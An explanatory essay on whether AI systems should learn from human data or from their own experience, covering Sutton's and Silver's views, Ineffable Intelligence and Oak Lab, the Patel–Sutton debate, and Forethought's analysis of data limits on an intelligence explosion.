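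### From scratch, and without a checker

These results refute the claim that a system that starts from human data cannot pass human level. Models that began by imitating human text have solved problems that the people who wrote it had failed to solve. Someone could still argue that a human expert with enough time and the right reading could have found each solution, but a system limited to human level would not make more progress in six months than mathematicians had made in three decades.

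The results can't show that starting from human text is better than starting from scratch, because no published system appears to have learned research mathematics as a whole from random weights, which leaves nothing to compare with the models of 2026. A system that started from scratch might find stranger and more powerful mathematics, as AlphaGo Zero found new corner sequences in Go. Lean would give it exact rules and reliably check its proofs, but it would still lack an opponent, and random strings of symbols almost never prove anything interesting. AlphaTensor avoided these difficulties because it worked on one kind of puzzle and could measure partial progress.

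It is also uncertain whether fields without checkable answers will follow the same path. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems will not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI's Olympiad team, by contrast, sees its methods as a way to handle tasks that are hard to verify. That view has some support, because a written Olympiad proof is harder to grade than a numerical answer. But experts usually agree on whether such a proof is right, and they agree much less often on whether a business plan or a novel is good.

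Even in mathematics, checking covers only part of what people want. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Among the rest, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. A proof can also pass every check without explaining anything. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean can confirm that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also hoped to learn why, and no program can yet score how well a proof explains that.

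## The plan to build superintelligence without human data

No published system has learned a subject as broad as research mathematics from random weights. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has founded a company to build a system that would learn everything that way. Richard Sutton, his former teacher, has cofounded another company based on much the same reasoning, though it is less opposed to using human data.

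### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, launched in London in April 2026. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe so far. The fullest description of the plan is *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin. They describe a "superlearner" that learns only from the consequences of its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. It would begin with basic movement and then rediscover language, science and mathematics inside "a world built to teach it".

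In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one. He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence because they learn from human intelligence instead of building their own.

The company has hired people who know how hard it is to do without human data. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). In a short test run without human replays, AlphaStar never caught up with the easiest built-in bot. In June, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported that the company had chosen Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for computing power.

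As of early December 2026, Ineffable appears to have published no paper, demonstration or benchmark result. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a set of forecasts about the company, gives November 2027 as the median date for a first public result, with an 80% interval from April 2027 to September 2029. It gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will involve games or simulated environments, and a 22% chance that no public result will appear by the end of 2028.

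Mastering another game would add little evidence on the disputed question, since AlphaZero and OpenAI Five already mastered hard games without human examples. FutureSearch quotes Silver as saying that generative language, video and code are "in good hands" elsewhere. If Ineffable stays away from those fields, a direct comparison between its learner and a language model may not come for a long time.

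### Oak Lab and learning that never stops

In "The Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of from short separate conversations. These agents would act through instruments and machines as well as text, and might reason in ways that no person would. Their rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a user's heart rate or the strength of a new material, rather than from someone's opinion of an answer. One of the paper's main examples, AlphaProof, started from human text and proofs, so the paper makes a stronger case for moving beyond human data than for never using it.

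Sutton is pursuing this vision at Oak Lab, which he founded in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn from events as they happen, without storing or replaying data. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a few light bulbs use. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton considers today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework them thoroughly.

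His design for such an agent is called Oak, short for "Options and Knowledge". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes an agent in which every component keeps learning. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how far a new example can move it, and the agent learns these step sizes too. It also builds its own abstractions in five steps:

1. It constructs a feature of its situation, for example that a door is open.
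2. It gives itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option for doing so. The blogger galtay defines an option as a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it follows the option.
5. It uses the model to plan.

An agent that has learned to open doors this way can plan a route through a building in terms of doors instead of muscle movements. But Oak is still largely a plan. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that he and Javed had "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out all the steps.

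Unlike Ineffable, which wants to remove human data, Oak Lab mainly wants models to keep learning after training. Javed told Sequoia that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, but that a language model then stops learning just when people begin to use it. He thinks Oak Lab's methods require a new model trained from the beginning, because the network must learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge. That model could still learn from human text.

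### Human data is finite

The simplest argument against human data is that it runs out. Sutton told Sequoia that language models first supported his bitter lesson because absorbing the whole internet let them use enormous amounts of computation. He said they later became a warning because the internet is finite and more examples are hard to get. He was less certain about the outcome at a lecture in May 2026, where he said that we will "just have to see" whether an opposing approach eventually overtakes language models (The Tech, 2026).

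Sutton and Javed add that no agent can hold a complete model of the world, and no dataset can cover it, because the world contains many other minds about as complex as the agent's own. They call this the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for instance, has to learn what a particular client likes, which nobody could have written down in advance. The agent must therefore keep learning wherever it is.

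In the Dwarkesh Podcast response, Patel borrows the fossil-fuel comparison, which he credits to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that fossil fuels are finite, but that no civilization could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without a cheap and plentiful fuel in between. Silver himself calls human data "an amazing shortcut", which gives a beginner little reason to avoid it.

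Because the supply of human data is finite, training can't rely on imitation alone, and developers have already responded by adding RL. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that new techniques such as RL kept overall progress going in 2025. These limits are not a reason to avoid using the human data that exists.

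Experience is also less plentiful than it looks, because each piece may teach very little. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 50% this is one bit. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, and at one in a million about 0.00002. Patel points out that a language model in RL may write tens of thousands of tokens to earn that one small signal, whereas human text provides a target for every token.

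Sutton answered in his interview with Patel that an agent learns from everything it senses, not just from the reward. DreamerV3's results support this, since its performance depended more on learning to reconstruct what it observed than on predicting rewards. The extra information makes learning from experience much more efficient than the formula suggests, but only once the agent can reach situations worth learning about.

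### Goals and ground truth

Sutton also objected on more philosophical grounds to Patel's suggestion that pretraining gives a model a prior, meaning initial beliefs that later learning can correct. Sutton replied that a prior must be a first guess at some truth, and that predicting text involves no such truth. In RL, he argued, the right action is the one that brings reward, but nothing defines the right thing to say when a language model imitates a conversation, so training can't give the model a first guess at it.

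Sutton also denies that a language model has a real model of the world, because the next token it predicts is what a speaker should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to reply and get a sensible prediction. Sutton accepted that the model would answer, but said that it would not change if its prediction turned out to be wrong.

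Patel replies on practical grounds that a prior can be useful without containing a goal, because training on human text led models to produce right answers often enough for RL to begin. This agrees with the reasoning experiments, in which models that hardly ever succeeded learned almost nothing.

The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus combined a model of human play with expected reward. The model had no goal, but it helped because the reward supplied one. This is consistent with Sutton's account, since he told Patel that people can provide prior knowledge in RL because the reward lets the system check it. A pretrained language model that practices mathematics with a proof checker meets that condition, even if its pretraining provided no such check.

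When Patel mentioned that models could now solve olympiad problems, Sutton said that mathematics was a special case. A system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, but it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting. That distinction is fair, but it also implies a limit on what a system can learn from experience alone. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from the use of AI agents, points out that an agent working in an open environment has no automatic way to tell whether it has done what the task required. The agent can check its predictions by watching what happens, but it needs a reward to judge whether the outcome was good, and someone has to provide that reward.

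In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Sutton argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries. Mathematical results from the following months are hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems, mostly from a single prompt to one agent, and more than half of the results came without a complete formal proof. He could answer that such models have had a great deal of RL and no longer merely imitate, but then the discoveries came from combining RL with learning from human data, which he advises against.

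### Do people get locked in?

Sutton's strongest claim is that starting with human knowledge has always been bad in practice, though he sees no reason in principle why it has to be. He told Patel that this is because people get psychologically locked into the human-knowledge approach, but added that he was speculating. He similarly told Sequoia that researchers who were fond of human knowledge wanted it to win, so they played down learning.

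This claim is about researchers rather than networks, and it is somewhat plausible. Javed thinks that new learning algorithms will almost certainly perform worse than current ones before they perform better, and that large companies with a product to sell can't accept that temporary drop in performance. If he is right, the success of language models could delay a better method even if their weights would be a good starting point for it.

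The historical record is less clear than Sutton suggests, however. "The Bitter Lesson" drew on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where general methods that used more computation overtook programs that researchers had written by hand to reflect their own understanding. But in speech and vision, the winning methods learned from recordings that people had transcribed and images that people had labeled. Those two cases therefore support learning from human data, even though they count against writing human knowledge into programs by hand.

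Go is the most relevant case in this dispute. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by not using human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did beat AlphaGo Master, but starting from human games wasn't the only way Master differed from it, and Master was already far better than any person. Patel likewise points out that starting from human games didn't prevent AlphaGo from becoming superhuman.

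Recent practice doesn't look much like lock-in either. DeepSeek left out worked examples as soon as it had a base model that could learn without them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have put great effort into RL. But nearly everyone has kept pretraining. That could be because of the lock-in Sutton describes or because nobody has found anything else that works as well, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

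When Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still hold in a world with millions of AI researchers, Sutton called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

### Squirrels, children and seal hunters

Sutton also argues from nature. He told Patel that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things, and that psychologists know of no basic learning process called imitation. Babies wave their arms and move their eyes without examples to copy. School came very late in human history, and squirrels learn a great deal about the world without it. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

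Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how culture accumulates. An Arctic hunter has to find a seal, make the right bait, kill the animal and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat. No individual could work all this out alone. Young hunters copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and over many generations the group develops a skill that nobody designed. Patel concluded that to understand how people got to the moon, we should study how they differ from squirrels.

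Sutton agreed with Henrich's account but considered what it describes a small addition to trial and error. They disagree more about which part of intelligence is hard to build than about the facts. Sutton thinks the hard part is what squirrels and people share, and that language is a thin layer on top. Language models have reversed the expected order, since they can prove theorems but can't learn a new job the way a person does. This is evidence against treating language as the easy last step, but it also supports Sutton's complaint that the models lack something basic.

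His best point is that when a child hears the word "Paris", nobody supplies the muscle movements that produce it. Javed added that another speaker's exact movements would be wrong for the child, because every mouth is different. The child knows how the word should sound and has to discover how to make that sound.

Behavior cloning is therefore a poor description of how children learn, but children still depend on human examples. Human data can show a learner what to achieve even when it can't supply the actions. One version of the Minecraft agent Mirror learned in a similar way. A video model trained on human play showed it what should happen next, and it found the right keys by trying them.

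Javed accepts this much, since he wants agents to meet human culture as part of their experience and learn from it. Sutton thinks copying will save far more effort than learning from people, because a digital agent can start as a copy of one that has already learned, while every child has to start again. But the first agent would still have to do that learning itself. Sutton also told Sequoia that he takes animal learning as an inspiration rather than a constraint, so the argument from nature has limited force.

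### Imitation as a temporary aid

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, holds a view that fits Patel's for early AI systems and Sutton's for later ones. He regards imitation as a temporary aid that developers use to get a first working system and discard once RL works.

Go fits this description well. Minecraft fits less well, since DreamerV3 found diamonds without human video but didn't replace VPT on equal terms. In mathematics the later step hasn't happened. AlphaProof began with human text and human proofs, and as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, so did the general models that overtook it. DeepSeek discarded worked examples for R1-Zero but brought some back to make R1's output readable.

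Diplomacy is a more serious exception, because self-play couldn't teach DORA the habits of the people it played with. Even with better RL, an agent would need data from human games, or some other contact with people, to learn those habits.

The word "discard" can also mean two things. A developer might keep the old weights and train for so long that the human start no longer matters, though the chess experiments showed no sign of this over the range they covered. Or the developer might start again with random weights, using what people learned from the first system about the network, the search and the reward, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero.

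Patel thinks a general learner that starts from nothing will probably one day outperform the best systems trained on human data. He also thinks that if language models reach human-level intelligence first, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Those language models would have learned how to design AI from human text, even if the systems they built needed none.

### Making data that no person could write

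Even if AI systems start by learning from human data, we still have to ask what happens once they have learned all they can from it. Forethought, a research institute, studied this in September 2026 while looking at a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. It expects a shortage of data to slow the explosion in two ways.

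Today developers improve the quality of their data mostly by extracting what people already know. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and notes that the startup Mechanize turns existing software into RL environments. This works until the data is about as good as the best experts can make it. Beyond that level nobody has the knowledge to extract, so AI systems must make the data themselves. A model might reason at length to produce a better solution than it could give quickly, and then train on that solution. It might also write problems harder than any that exist, since writing a problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

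AlphaGo Zero was already trained this way: search found better moves, and the network learned from them. Forethought adds that data in many areas has been close to expert level for some time, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

The other delay, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax, comes from new ideas. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material exists yet. The system can write a paper, but current models need far more examples than people do, so a handful of papers would teach them little. They might match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind on the ones AI had invented. To avoid this, they would have to generate many varied examples or find a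 way to learn from fewer.

Forethought expects progress to continue and accelerate despite both problems. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, but each takes 50% longer. They would then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would be slower but still accelerate. This depends on the slowdown staying about the same. If the slowdown factor doubled at every step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each advance would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought argues that the slowdown would stay steady because all new ideas equally lack an existing literature.

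Its answer to the shortage of data about ordinary jobs is close to Sutton's. A learning algorithm can transfer very well to a new task, as AlphaZero's did from Go to chess, even though a trained network often transfers badly. So AI systems doing research in a data center could first look for an algorithm that learns a job from as few examples as a person needs, then apply it to the rest of the economy. Sutton and Javed are looking for such an algorithm now rather than waiting for language models to find it.

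### What a learner from scratch would need

A learner without human data depends on its environment, its rewards and its computing power. Ineffable's plan relies most on the environment. FutureSearch found that the company had advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", which suggests that people will build much of it.

Javed objects to this approach in general, though he wasn't speaking about Ineffable. When the Sequoia interviewers mentioned that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, he asked how many engineers had built the simulator. They would have watched the car fail on real roads and corrected the simulator, probably several times. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience and correct it when a prediction fails. Sutton added that any program people write will describe a small world, and that the real world will always differ from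 it in ways that matter.

A simulator also limits what the agent can discover. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulated world, the laws it finds would be the ones the simulator's programmers put there. Finding them would be an impressive demonstration of learning, but discovering new physics would require measurements from the real world. Language has the same convention problem as Diplomacy, because the agents would have to learn English from people or their writing before anyone could ask them a question.

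Learning in the real world avoids these difficulties but is slow. To collect as much experience as OpenAI Five had, 45,000 years, a company would need to run 45,000 robots for a year. Oak Lab hopes its systems will need much less experience by learning more from each moment, which is one reason its success depends on new algorithms.

The agent must carry its skills from one situation to another, whichever world it learns in. Patel raised Toby Ord's point that DeepMind's game-playing systems had to train separately for each game. Sutton said that DeepMind had not tried to build one agent for all of them. But he also said that no current method is good at making networks generalize, and that researchers adjust their systems by hand until they generalize. A superlearner trained in simulated worlds would need to generalize well before it could be useful outside them.

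**Rewards.** Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary: winning for a chess player, something to do with nuts for a squirrel. He would add a reward for coming to understand the environment better. For goals that take years, he relies on temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward it can expect from situation s, and after each step it learns from

r + V(s′) − V(s),

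where r is the reward just received and s′ is the new situation (the full version gives later rewards less weight). If a chess player captures a piece and its estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%, the difference of 0.15 reinforces the capture at once. A founder who hopes to sell a company in ten years can learn from this month's progress in the same way.

This spreads a reward back over the steps that led to it, but the agent can't learn the estimates without getting some rewards first. If it has never won, it has no reason to value one situation above another. Self-play solves this in games because one of the players always wins. For an agent meant to make scientific breakthroughs, someone must provide easier goals along the way or a measure of curiosity that leads it in a useful direction.

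The plan may also need human data to produce useful rewards. In "The Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a goal, such as getting fitter, in ordinary words, and that a network could turn it into a reward based on measurements like heart rate and steps walked. The network would have to understand what the user means, and the obvious way to teach it that is with human text.

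**Computing power** can't make up for a badly designed world. In the 20-step example from the first section, a thousand times as much computation would only reduce the 10^34 tries to the equivalent of 10^31. A sequence of worlds in which each skill is within reach once the previous one is learned would help far more. Oak Lab's 20-watt goal is further off. Javed says it is impossible with current technology, and Sutton's estimate of ten years assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would increase it about a hundredfold.

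AI could do some of the design work. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate part of its research. Language models, which are already good at programming, could also write simulated worlds. If Ineffable's engineers use them for that, human text will have helped shape the worlds in which the superlearner learns, even if the superlearner is never trained on any.
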